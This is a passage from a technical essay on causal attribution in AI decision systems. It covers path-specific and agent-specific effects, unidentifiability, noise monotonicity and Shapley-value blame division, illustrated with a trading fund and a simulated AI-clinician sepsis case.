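It does so with two proxies, which are imperfect indicators of the hidden state S. Suppose a volatility alarm sounds on 90 percent of disorderly days and 20 percent of calm ones. When the agent holds, the probability of a large loss is 0.1 in a calm market and 0.4 in a disorderly one. The fund looks for a bridge function, which is a function of the alarm whose average in each state equals the probability of a large loss in that state. Its value here is 0.443 when the alarm sounds and 0.014 when it doesn't, since 0.9 × 0.443 + 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.443 + 0.8 × 0.014 = 0.1. The fund can then average the bridge function over its records of the alarm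 without observing S.

In practice the fund would not know the alarm's error rates, so it needs a second proxy, such as a survey of dealers. It chooses the bridge function so that the function's average matches the average loss at every level of the survey. A second bridge function incorporates the agent's behaviour on failure days. Finally, the fund averages this second function over the alarm's readings on days without a failure.

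Given the hidden market state, the alarm proxy must be independent of the bank failure, the survey and the agent's action, though it may affect the loss. The survey proxy must be independent of the action and the loss, though the failure may affect it directly. If the proxies are discrete, each needs at least as many levels as the hidden state. The conditions on the action are hard to meet for an AI agent because they rule out any indicator the agent reads, and a trading agent probably reads the best ones. The method still requires cross-world independence.

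### Reporting a range

A fund that wants the original path-specific effect can report the values the effect takes as t runs from 0 to 0.3. This changes neither the question nor the assumptions. For a market state with k levels, the effect is a weighted sum of k² joint probabilities. The data supply the weights and the totals that the probabilities must add up to, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible effect. Miles lists three sets of published bounds on natural indirect effects for cases where cross-world independence fails, including one he published with colleagues in 2017.

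General-purpose bounds can be much too wide. The July 2026 paper derives an upper limit on the gap between a twin effect and the natural effect for any binary outcome. With the fund's numbers, that limit is 0.65 for the market's own path. But because S has only two levels, the fund can calculate directly that the gap is at most 0.05.

Daniel and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis that varies the unknown quantity over a plausible range. They assume that the witness is normally distributed and vary the share of its unexplained variance that is common to the worlds with and without the cause, from 0 to 1. This leaves out negative correlations, which caused the most disagreement in the 2026 simulations. For the fund, the same restriction would mean t ≥ 0.21 and would put the necessary indirect effect between 0.096 and 0.107. The narrower range is reasonable if the fund can argue that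 failures seldom calm the market. Otherwise it should report the full range.

### Choosing a measure

Much of the choice depends on whether the fund wants to change the agent or explain what it did.

| What the fund wants to know about failure days | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How much would a failure raise the risk if the agent could never sell? | Controlled direct effect | 0.12 |
| How much lower would the risk be if the agent saw a random ordinary day's market? | Organic indirect effect | 0.107 |
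| How much lower would the risk be if a random rule sold at the ordinary rate instead of the failure-day rate? | Interventional indirect effect | 0.082 |
| How much did the agent's own reaction to the failure add? | Necessary indirect effect | 0.096 to 0.132 |

The first three rows describe policies. For policies, the substitutes are better than the path-specific effect, because a fund can adopt a rule but cannot show its agent a market that never existed. The fund should not describe the difference between the total and controlled effects (0.104) as the agent's contribution. Miles shows that such a difference can be nonzero even if the cause never affects the mediator, because it also includes the interaction between the cause and the mediator.

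Only the measure in the last row explains what happened, and only a range is available for it. The point values in the other rows are easy to mistake for it. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 16 applied studies that estimated interventional effects. All 16 studies contained statements that blurred the difference between interventional and natural effects.

If the fund only wants to know whether any of the effect ran through the agent, a twin effect is a sound test when the witness has two values. When the witness has more than two values, a nonzero result could come from mixing different kinds of day, so the fund should first check whether the range for the natural effect excludes zero. To find out whether headlines matter, the fund can use the grouped formula, or the proximal method if it has no record of the market state. None of the substitutes can safely rank the agent's path against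 the market's when the two are close.

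## Several agents acting over many steps

In the earlier examples, one agent made one decision. In many systems, several decision-makers act repeatedly and react to one another, so changing one action can affect the outcome by changing what the others do afterwards.

Triantafyllou and colleagues represent such a system as a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step t the environment is in a state S_t, and each agent i chooses an action A_{i,t} after observing that state. The state and the actions together determine how likely each possible next state is. The structural equations extend those for one agent's sequential decisions:

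- S_0 = f_0(noise)
- A_{i,t} = f_i(S_t, noise)
- S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_{1,t}, …, A_{n,t}, noise)

Each variable has its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. The function f_i is agent i's policy. The state must include everything that carries over from one step to the next, such as an agent's memory, because no other arrows connect the steps. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run.

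### A clinician who can override an AI

The main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. A clinician then either accepts the recommendation, which counts as taking no action in the model, or replaces it with another treatment.

Suppose the AI's first recommendation was a* and the patient died, but a different recommendation, a, might have saved the patient. We want to measure the part of the recommendation's effect on the patient's survival that runs through the clinician.

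With only one round, a path-specific effect does this by having the clinician act as they would have after seeing a, while the patient still gets a* if the clinician accepts the recommendation. With more rounds, the clinician can also react to the patient's later condition and to the AI's later recommendations, so it is less obvious which arrows in the causal graph should carry the change.

### Path-specific effects that mislead

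One option is to change only the recommendation that the clinician sees. The patient's condition still develops as it would after a*, apart from anything the clinician does differently, and the AI repeats its recorded recommendations in later rounds. If the clinician reacts only to the patient, this effect is always zero, because nothing the clinician reacts to changes.

Yet such a clinician can determine whether the patient survives. Suppose the AI recommends ventilation, which keeps the patient looking stable while an infection spreads. The clinician sees no reason to step in, the AI recommends ventilation again, and the patient dies. If the AI had recommended no treatment in the first round, the patient would have become critical, and the clinician would have taken over and given antibiotics in time. The path-specific effect through the clinician is zero, even though the clinician's reaction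 would have saved the patient.

The other option is to let the new recommendation affect the patient as well, while the AI still repeats its recorded recommendations afterwards. This effect can be positive even if the clinician never overrides a recommendation. Suppose antibiotics in the first round would have cured the patient. If the AI recommends them, the clinician accepts as always and the patient recovers. The measure attributes the recovery to the route through the clinician, even though the clinician's behaviour did not change.

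### Three worlds

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid both problems with the agent-specific effect, which is the effect of one action on the outcome that is carried by the later actions of a chosen set of agents. It compares three worlds that share the same noise. With the clinician as the chosen agent, they are:

| World | First recommendation | Clinician's actions | AI's later recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
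| Altered | a | Free to respond | Free to respond |
| Original | a* | Free to respond | Free to respond |
| Mixed | a* | Copied from the altered world | Copied from the original world |

The agent-specific effect is the difference between the mixed world and the original one. If Y = 1 means that the patient survives, N is the set of chosen agents and R is the set of all the others, it is

P(Y(a*, A_N(a), A_R(a*)) = 1) − P(Y(a*) = 1),

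where A_N(a) stands for everything the chosen agents do after the altered action. For a recorded trajectory, both probabilities are conditional on the record, and the other agents simply repeat their recorded actions. The second term is then 0 if the patient died.

In the mixed world of the ventilation example, the patient receives ventilation in the first round and the clinician's antibiotics in the second. If the antibiotics would still have worked, the agent-specific effect is 1. If the clinician never overrides, the clinician's actions are the same in the altered and original worlds, so the mixed world is identical to the original and the effect is 0.

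This zero depends on how the model codes acceptance. If the model instead coded the clinician's action as the treatment they approved, a clinician who always agreed would choose treatment a in the altered world. Copying that choice would give the patient a, so the agent-specific effect would equal the total effect. Coding acceptance as no action makes sense for measuring how much the clinician's own judgement changed the result, but an investigator who thinks approving a treatment is itself a decision might prefer the other coding.

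The definition also starts from the original action, which makes it the many-step counterpart of the sufficient indirect effect. Suppose a is giving a patient a harmful drug, and the clinician would have noticed the damage and given an antidote. The mixed world contains the antidote but not the drug, so the effect measures what an antidote does to a patient who does not need it. It leaves out the clinician's contribution to rescuing the patient in the altered world.

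### Sorting the arrows into three groups

An ordinary path-specific effect cannot express this quantity because such an effect combines only two worlds, and the mixed world involves three versions of the patient's condition after the first round. The clinician reacts to the condition from the altered world, and the AI reacts to the condition from the original world. The patient's later health depends on a third condition, which results from combining a* with the clinician's copied action.

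Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore define a fixed path-specific effect. The cause keeps its original value, and each arrow in the causal graph belongs to one of three groups:

- Effect arrows carry values from the altered world.
- Reference arrows carry values from the original world.
- All other arrows carry whatever values arise in the mixed world.

The agent-specific effect is the case in which the effect arrows are those leaving the chosen agents' later actions, and the reference arrows are those leaving the other agents' later actions. An ordinary path-specific effect needs no reference arrows. We calculate the ordinary effect by setting the cause to its altered value, letting the blocked arrows carry values from the original world, and comparing the result with the original world.

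### Why the data do not determine the effect

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, in the general model where all agents act at once, the agent-specific effect is not identifiable if the outcome lies more than one step after the altered action. At one step, the effect is zero because no later action has had time to influence the outcome, so the theorem covers every case in which the agents' later actions could matter. The proof uses the state immediately after the altered action as a recanting witness. Experiments on the process would not make the effect identifiable.

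The theorem doesn't apply to the single-round hospital case, because the only variable on both routes is the recommendation, whose value we set. The mediation formula therefore still works.

The version for a recorded trajectory has a further difficulty, because it involves actions that differ from those in the record. We have to infer what would have happened to this patient under another treatment from what happened under the one they received.

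### Putting the possible results in order

Noise monotonicity, under which more noise never lowers a variable's value, makes that inference possible. It requires an ordering of each variable's values. Suppose the probabilities for a patient's next state are:

| | Dies | Critical | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The patient received treatment 1 and became critical. We can represent the noise as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and order the states from worst to best. Under treatment 1, the patient dies if the noise is below 0.5, becomes critical if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and is stable if it is higher. Since this patient became critical, the noise was between 0.5 and 0.8. Under treatment 2, any noise above 0.5 leaves the patient stable, so this patient would certainly have been stable.

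The general formula gives the probability that a variable would take the value x under direct causes p and the value x′ under direct causes p′. Write F(x | p) for the probability of x or anything lower in the ordering, and F⁻(x | p) for the probability of anything strictly lower. The joint probability is

max(0, min(F(x | p), F(x′ | p′)) − max(F⁻(x | p), F⁻(x′ | p′))).

The probability of being critical under treatment 1 and stable under treatment 2 is min(0.8, 1) − max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.3. This equals the total probability of becoming critical under treatment 1, which confirms the result. Because the noise terms are independent, multiplying such probabilities across variables and steps determines any counterfactual about the trajectory, including the agent-specific effect.

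However, the answer depends on how we order the states. Suppose we order them as critical, dies, stable. A patient then becomes critical under either treatment whenever the noise is below 0.3, so this patient would certainly have been critical under treatment 2 too. Both models reproduce the table exactly.

The same construction works for any process and any orderings. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per value, with lengths equal to the recorded probabilities, and arrange the segments in the chosen order. Every order reproduces the recorded probabilities, so we cannot confirm noise monotonicity from a good fit to the log.

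Earlier work required a strict form of monotonicity, in which any change in the noise changes the variable. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, prove that counterfactuals are identifiable under this condition. They also show that independent noise alone is not enough. In their example, the noise U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome is U when the cause is present. When the cause is absent, the outcome is U − 1 in one model and −U in another, and these have the same distribution. If we observe −0.2 without the cause, the outcome with the cause would have been 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. The weaker condition of Triantafyllou and colleagues allows many noise values to produce the same result, as they must when a variable has only a few possible values.

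Health measured on a single scale has a natural order from worst to best. But the simulated patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes, and it is unclear whether a fast heartbeat with normal blood sugar ranks above or below a normal heartbeat with abnormal blood sugar. Treatments have no obvious order. The clinician's nine possible actions, including acceptance, alone have 362,880 possible orderings.

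Reversing the ordering of a variable's values changes nothing, since replacing the noise u with 1 − u turns one model into the other. A variable with two values has only two orderings, each the reverse of the other, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. For such a variable, noise monotonicity implies the ordinary monotonicity that set t to 0.3 for the fund. Oberst and Sontag (2019) describe ordinary monotonicity as "plausible (though untestable)" in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. With three or more values, the analyst also has to assume a particular ordering.

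### Estimating the effect from one trajectory

Once the orderings are fixed, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate the agent-specific effect by sampling:

1. Draw a value for every noise term that is consistent with the recorded trajectory. For the patient who became critical, this means a number between 0.5 and 0.8.
2. Run the process with the altered action and this noise, let every agent respond, and save what the chosen agents do.
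3. Run it again with the original action and the same noise. Force the chosen agents to repeat their saved actions and all the others to repeat their recorded ones.
4. Check whether the outcome of interest occurs.

After many draws, the estimate is the share of mixed runs in which the outcome occurs, minus 1 if the outcome occurred in the record or minus 0 if it did not. The estimate is unbiased if the model reproduces the true probabilities and the orderings are right. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 draws per effect, which keeps the standard error to 0.05 or less. More draws would reduce the standard error but not any error from a wrong ordering.

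### What the 2024 simulations found

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In each, they generated runs that ended in failure and tried every alternative action the agents could have taken. They kept the actions that would very probably have turned the failure into a success.

In the first environment, Graph, six agents move through a network in four steps, going up, down or straight, and try to finish with two agents at each of three final nodes. After a random first move, each agent follows a shared strategy but makes a random move 5 to 30 percent of the time, depending on the agent. From 500 failed runs, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.75. They built the environment to satisfy noise monotonicity with the ordering up, down, straight, so they could calculate the correct agent-specific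 effects and check the estimates against them.

The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rates of random moves were wrong by up to 5 percentage points. Wrong orderings could cause large errors even in this small environment, although the error was relatively low when the researchers reversed the correct ordering. A reversed ordering describes the same model, so the remaining error in that case was presumably sampling error. The six orderings of three moves therefore amount to three different models.

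The second environment adapts a sepsis simulator from Oberst and Sontag. The AI and the clinician try to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier. To give the clinician reasons to disagree with the AI, the researchers trained it on probabilities that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated the benefit of drugs that raise blood pressure. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations. The researchers generated 100 failed runs at each level of trust and selected 9,197 alternative actions that each had a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8.

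As trust rose, the average effect of the AI's actions through the clinician fell, reaching zero at full trust, when the clinician accepted every recommendation. The effect of the clinician's actions through the AI rose. The path-specific effect that lets a new recommendation reach the patient showed a weaker trend for the clinician and stayed positive at full trust.

The result at full trust had to be zero, because a clinician who always accepts does the same thing in every world. It shows that the definition gives a sensible result in this case, but it is not a discovery about clinicians. Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest that the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI, but calculating it already requires the clinician's policy, and the rate of overriding in the log would measure trust more directly.

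At an intermediate trust level of 0.6, close to 40 percent of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's changed behaviour would probably have prevented the death even if the AI's recommendations had stayed the same. An investigator who looked only at the total effect could easily have blamed the AI's choice of treatment.

The 40 percent figure, however, covers only failed runs and only actions with a very large total effect. "Preventing the death" means only that the patient would not have died in the round when they did, so an action that delayed death by one round would count. The better treatment might also have been enough to prevent the death without the clinician, just as either a shock or a sale could be enough to cause a loss.

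The researchers knew the probabilities of the sepsis environment but not its true causal model, so they had to assume orderings. They repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orderings and found the same trends. The zero at full trust would be the same under any ordering, but the repeats do support the other averages. They give much weaker support for a judgement about one patient, because errors in individual cases can cancel out in an average over thousands of actions.

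### Later work and the move to ranges

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) repeated the sepsis study with 600 failed runs and 8,728 alternative actions. The clinician's share again fell to zero at full trust, and the trends again held under five other sets of orderings. They still assumed noise monotonicity but acknowledged that such assumptions often fail in practice, and proposed bounding the counterfactual probabilities instead.

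Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, model the agents as players in a game with random transitions and define a retrospective measure of each player's responsibility. *COSAC* (2026), a method for training teams whose members act in sequence, divides an agent's credit into a direct effect and an effect through the agents that act after it. The second part is zero if later agents ignore earlier actions. This clean division assumes that the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions from each action. The assumption fails when actions interact, as when one agent gives a drug and another gives its antidote.

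For processes with a single agent, *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for the lowest and highest probability of each counterfactual transition across all compatible causal models. The average width of these ranges was 0.14 in the sepsis simulator and 0.65 in a small grid world with very unreliable movement. These widths describe single transitions, and the uncertainty can accumulate over a trajectory.

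Lally and colleagues narrow the ranges with two assumptions. One is that a result that could have occurred but did not cannot become more likely than usual under a different action. For the critical patient above, this limits the probability of being stable under treatment 2 to its usual 0.5, whereas noise monotonicity with the worst-to-best ordering gives 1. This assumption and noise monotonicity both sound reasonable, but they contradict each other. Without either, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The choice matters less in the sepsis simulator, where dropping both of Lally and colleagues' assumptions widened the average range only from 0.138 to 0.140.

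In *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, Zhou and Sun (2026) derive the narrowest possible ranges for any number of variables if the record is complete and the noise is independent. A complete record fixes how each variable responded to its actual causes, and the noise terms remain independent given that record. The range for each unobserved response can therefore be calculated separately, and for any combination of values within those ranges, there is a single model that produces all of them.

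In one of Zhou and Sun's examples, a first event raises the probability of a second from 0.3 to 0.6, and the second raises the probability of a bad outcome from 0.2 to 0.8. All three occurred. The probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the first event is between 0.375 and 1, and assuming monotonicity gives exactly 0.375. Zhou and Sun prove that monotonicity always gives the smallest contribution compatible with the data when every variable has two values, all the recorded values are 1 and we ask about setting some of them to 0, so in these cases it is not a neutral way to choose a value from the range.

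Their method does not extend directly to agent-specific effects over several rounds. The mixed world combines the original recommendation with the clinician's actions from the altered world. Zhou and Sun's formula for such combinations assumes that no mediator influences another through a variable that is not a mediator. Repeated treatment violates this assumption because the clinician's first action changes the patient's condition, which influences the next action.

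However, their ranges do cover a closely related quantity. Under the altered recommendation, we can compare the patient's chances when the clinician responds frely with the patient's chances when the clinician repeats their recorded actions, which don't have to be inferred. This comparison gives the right answer in the cases where the path-specific effects failed. It is zero for a clinician who never overrides, and it detects the clinician who would have given antibiotics to the critical patient. It also counts the rescue with the antidote, which the agent-specific effect leaves out. For an investigation of a single death, a range for this quantity seems more useful than a precise agent-specific effect that depends on an arbitrary ordering of treatments.

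## Dividing an effect among agents and environment

An agent-specific effect covers only the part of an action's effect that runs through a chosen set of agents. Accounting for the whole effect also requires the part that runs through the environment, and the parts must add up to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose such a division in their second paper. They first separate the part that runs through later actions from the part that runs through the environment, then divide the first among individual agents and the second among individual states.

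### The causal explanation formula

Their main case is a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of antibiotics with mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of ventilation, the probability of success would have been 0.82. Since the recorded treatment failed, the total counterfactual effect is 0.82.

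The probability of success depends on what the patient receives at step 10 and on what the clinician and the AI do afterwards:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions as recorded | Later actions as they would follow vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | 0 | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | x | 0.82 |

The total agent-specific effect, in which the chosen set contains every agent, is 0.374. The state-specific effect is x. Here the patient receives vasopressors, but the clinician and the AI repeat their recorded actions, so the treatment can affect the outcome only through the patient's condition.

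The reverse state-specific effect starts from the lower right cell. It restores ventilation at step 10 but keeps the later actions that would have followed vasopressors, which changes the probability by 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. The causal explanation formula is then

total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect,

or 0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446). The proof takes one line, because the upper right cell appears in both terms and cancels. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6 percent of the effect to the later responses of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4 percent to the patient's state.

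Like the fund's natural direct and indirect effects, the two forward effects, 0.374 and x, need not sum to the total, because the routes can interact. For example, vasopressors might keep a patient alive long enough for a later change of antibiotics to work. The formula's terms do sum to the total because it attributes this interaction to the patient's state.

This is the version of Pearl's exact decomposition that divides the fund's 0.56 into 0.12 for the agent and 0.44 for the market. The other order is also exact. It gives x to the patient's state and the remaining 0.82 − x to the agents. That remainder is the effect added by letting the agents respond once the patient has received vasopressors. The agents' 45.6 percent is therefore one of two defensible answers, and anyone who reports it should also report x.

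### Shapley values for the agents

The agents' part raises the same problem, because the effects through the clinician alone and through the AI alone may not add up to the effect through both. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide this part using Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in which players could join.

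Write ASE(S) for the agent-specific effect through a group S. The share of agent j among n agents is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [ASE(S with j) − ASE(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain j, including the empty group, whose effect is 0.

Two agents can join in only two orders. Suppose the effect is 0.10 through the clinician alone, 0.20 through the AI alone and 0.50 through both. The clinician adds 0.10 when joining first and 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 when joining second, so the clinician's share is the average, 0.20. The AI adds 0.20 when joining first and 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 when joining second, so its share is 0.30. Each agent's share equals its separate effect plus half of the interaction of 0.20.

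In the sepsis case, the AI's later recommendations receive about 0.22 and the clinician's later actions about 0.16. (The paper's suggestion that the clinician bear 73.5 percent of the blame leaves out the AI's share.)

Triantafyllou and colleagues justify the choice by four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total agent-specific effect.
- Invariance: an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
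- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group, and never falls when those amounts rise.

By a theorem of H. P. Young from 1985, only the Shapley value satisfies them all.

### Intrinsic contributions for the states

To calculate the environment's share of the effect, the paper borrows a measure from Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020). *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* explains the measure with three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is the part due to the delay B itself added. This can differ from the time C would have saved if B had been on time, since B may only have been waiting for A.

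In a structural causal model, what B adds is its noise term. Janzing and colleagues therefore measure a variable's intrinsic contribution by how much less uncertain the outcome becomes once we know that variable's noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply this to D, the difference between the outcomes in the two right-hand cells of the table. They go through the steps in order of time and record how far the variance of D falls as they learn each step's noise:

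score of a state = (fall in variance at that step / total variance of D) × reverse state-specific effect.

If the variance of D is 0.25 at first, 0.20 after step 11, 0.05 after step 12 and 0 after step 13, the three states receive 20, 60 and 20 percent of the reverse state-specific effect. In the sepsis case, nearly all of the uncertainty disappears at step 13. The scores always sum to that effect unless D has no variance, in which case every state scores 0.

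These scores show where the uncertainty about the effect lies, not where the effect passes. For example, a state that is certain to transmit a large improvement scores zero. The noise at each step also includes randomness in the agents' decisions, so a patient's state can score highly because the clinician was unpredictable.

Data alone also cannot determine an intrinsic contribution. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a random key. The encrypted text is statistically independent of the original, so a model that treats it as pure noise fits the data equally well. The original contributes half a bit of information in the encryption model and nothing in the noise model. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among such models by assuming noise monotonicity, as they do for agent-specific effects.

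### A planner that responds but receives no share

The first experiment takes place on a grid. A language model acts as the planner and instructs two actors, which were trained with reinforcement learning to follow simple instructions. Each actor takes an object from a box and delivers it to a location. Coloured cells along the way impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour.

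In the recorded run, both actors deliver pink objects and the total reward is 183.2. The researchers then force the second actor to pick up a green object instead. The planner responds by sending that actor to the green location, and the reward in the altered run shown in the paper is 199.0.

The second actor receives all of the agents' part of the effect. The first actor receives nothing because it behaves the same way in both runs. The planner changes its instruction but also receives nothing, because its instructions cannot change the environment directly. If we copy only the planner's new instruction into the original run, the second actor still repeats its recorded moves. If we instead copy the second actor's new moves, it takes the green route whatever the planner tells it.

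This zero results from copying actions and doesn't mean that the planner made no difference. The second actor took the green route because the planner told it to. If the calculation instead let the actor react to its instruction, the new route would require both a new instruction and an actor that obeys it, so by symmetry each would receive half of the effect. Under the paper's definition, an agent that only directs others can never receive a share, which is a serious limitation for systems in which one model delegates to many.

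In a second test, the researchers changed the planner's own instruction so that it told the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now ran through the second actor's response and none through the environment. The division therefore depends on which step in a causal chain the investigator changes.

The state scores in the first test also show the problem with variance. Four states received a score, one for each green cell the second actor crossed, and the scores declined over time. But in each cell, the average penalty is 40 without a matching object and 10 with one, so each cell contributes the same 30 points to the expected effect, apart from a slight discount for later rewards. The scores differ only because some penalties vary more around their average than others.

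### What the sepsis runs add

The second experiment uses the 8,728 alternative actions from failed sepsis treatments. The sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent. The Shapley shares always summed to the joint effect, but they do so by definition, so this is no evidence that the shares are right. If the separate effects account for only 5 percent of the joint effect, the other 95 percent is interaction, which the formula splits equally between the two agents. The shares would then be close to 50 percent each and reveal very little about either agent.

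For the state scores, the researchers kept 437 actions whose effect through the patient's state was large and variable enough to divide. In most of these cases, a few states received most of the score, which helps in deciding which of the patient's counterfactual states to estimate carefully.

Repeating the sepsis analysis with 10 random seeds changed the estimates little, and in the grid the true values lay within the standard errors. These checks test for sampling error, but they cannot determine whether the interaction should be attributed to the clinician, the AI or the patient's state, because that depends on the definitions.

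### What the axioms buy

The invariance axiom is redundant, because *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) derives the Shapley value from the other three axioms. It also considers the Banzhaf index, which gives every group the same weight. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index agree for two agents, so the sepsis shares would be the same under either. With more agents, the Banzhaf shares generally do not sum to the total.

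When several agents do the same thing, the efficiency and symmetry axioms largely determine how the effect is divided among them. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, repeat an example in which 100 fishermen overfish a lake, though 10 would have been enough to kill the fish. Each fisherman receives 1/100 of the effect. This is a reasonable way to divide a bill, but it needs care as a causal claim because the fish would still have died if any one fisherman had stopped.

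The averaging also includes groups whose combined behaviour would never occur. Suppose that, in the altered world, the clinician starts a new drug and the AI responds by withdrawing an old one that is dangerous in combination with it. To calculate the clinician's separate effect, we have to assume the patient takes both drugs, as if the AI had not noticed the new one. The patient dies in that case, and also if the AI withdraws the old drug but the clinician never starts the new one. Each agent therefore gets half the credit for the rescue, based on two treatments that neither would have chosen.

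*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) evaluates a group of language-model agents by replaying the original run until the first turn of an agent outside the group. From then on, agents in the group write new messages, while those outside it produce a baseline output, such as no action. This lets the agents in the group react to the changed conversation, but each agent's share depends on the chosen baseline. The shares also measure what an agent's participation contributed, not how much of a particular change the agent passed on.

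Fair shares can also be bad rewards. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, study a creator who can produce the same result in several ways. Suppose a programmer can build a feature worth 1 entirely from someone else's library, or write a version worth 0.1 alone. A rule that satisfies efficiency, gives nothing to non-contributors and adds up across projects must give the programmer 0 for the good version and 0.1 for the bad one. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no such rule can always reward the best choice, even if it meets only a weaker form of the last condition. Dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to any version restores the incentive but violates that condition. Shares that describe a past effect are therefore a poor basis for paying or training those agents. *On Blame Attribution* reports a related failure in Shapley values. They lack performance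 monotonicity, which roughly means that better behaviour should never earn an agent more blame.

### The cost of more agents

The number of groups doubles with each added agent, from 4 with two agents to 1,024 with 10 and more than a million with 20. Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a sampling method that needs on the order of n(log n)² evaluations for n agents and still produces shares that sum to the total. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that re-running altered systems becomes expensive and unstable in large language-model workflows.

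The amount of computation depends on what has to be rerun for each group of agents. In the grid, the language model took more than 90 percent of the time needed to sample an altered run. But an agent-specific effect copies every later action, so the agents have to run only once per draw of the noise, in the altered world, and then only the environment has to run again for each group. With a good simulator, this can take little computation even for 10 agents. By contrast, the method in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* requires the models to write new messages for each group.

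### Shares for arrows instead of agents

Singal and Michailidis apply Shapley's idea to the arrows of the causal graph. Their recursive Shapley value assigns the whole effect to the cause and then passes it down the graph. At each variable, the outgoing arrows are the players. When a group of them is evaluated, the arrows outside it carry the values they would have had without the change. The recursive Shapley value is the only one that satisfies four axioms: the total share flowing into a variable equals the total flowing out, equivalent arrows receive equal shares, redundant arrows receive nothing, and shares add up when two models are combined.

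*Shapley Flow* (2020) likewise assigns credit to arrows and requires the shares crossing any boundary between the causes and the outcome to sum to the whole effect. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also scores arrows, then gives each variable the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores.

For the fund's price shock, the recursive value averages the two orders. This gives the agent's path (0.12 + 0.24)/2 = 0.18 and the direct path (0.32 + 0.44)/2 = 0.38, so the agent's share is 32 percent. Singal and Michailidis criticise decompositions that use a reverse effect because the shares depend on which path comes first, an objection that also applies to the causal explanation formula. Triantafyllou and colleagues average over the orders among agents but fix the order between the agents and the environment, and it is hard to see why the two cases should differ.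 Averaging over the second order as well would give the agents in the sepsis case (0.374 + 0.82 − x)/2.

For the bank failure, where the market state is a recanting witness, the fund can compute the average of the sufficient and necessary indirect effects but neither effect alone. The sufficient effect is 0.012 + 0.12t and the necessary effect is 0.132 − 0.12t, where t is the unknown share of days that would be disorderly either way. The t terms cancel in the average, which is 0.072. The same cancellation occurs for any witness with two values if the noise terms are independent, but it can fail with three or more. Singal and Michailidis do not address problems of unknown quantities like t, because they assume that the causal model is known.

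The time needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of arrows in the graph. Sampling helps, but only for shallow graphs. In a test with three layers of seven variables, 100 samples took about 10 seconds, while five layers and 900 samples took around 7 hours. A day with 360 trading decisions has hundreds of layers, far more than either test.

### Skill and luck

Reinforcement learning has its own way of separating an agent from its environment. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who each choose lottery numbers. One wins a million dollars, but their choices were equally good, so the difference between them is luck. To measure luck over many steps, Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as a second agent whose actions are the random outcomes. They prove that

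G = V(s₀) + Σ_t γᵗ [A(s_t, a_t) + γB(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

where G is the total reward in one run, V(s₀) is the average reward from the starting state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A, the agent's advantage, is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. B is how much better the next state is than the average result of that action.

The same accounting works for the fund's losses. Suppose shocks come on 10 percent of days, so that the average probability of a large loss is 0.176:

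| Event | Probability of a large loss afterwards | Change | Due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock comes | 0.68 | +0.504 | Luck |
| Agent sells | 0.80 | +0.12 | Agent's action |
| Loss occurs | 1 | +0.20 | Luck |

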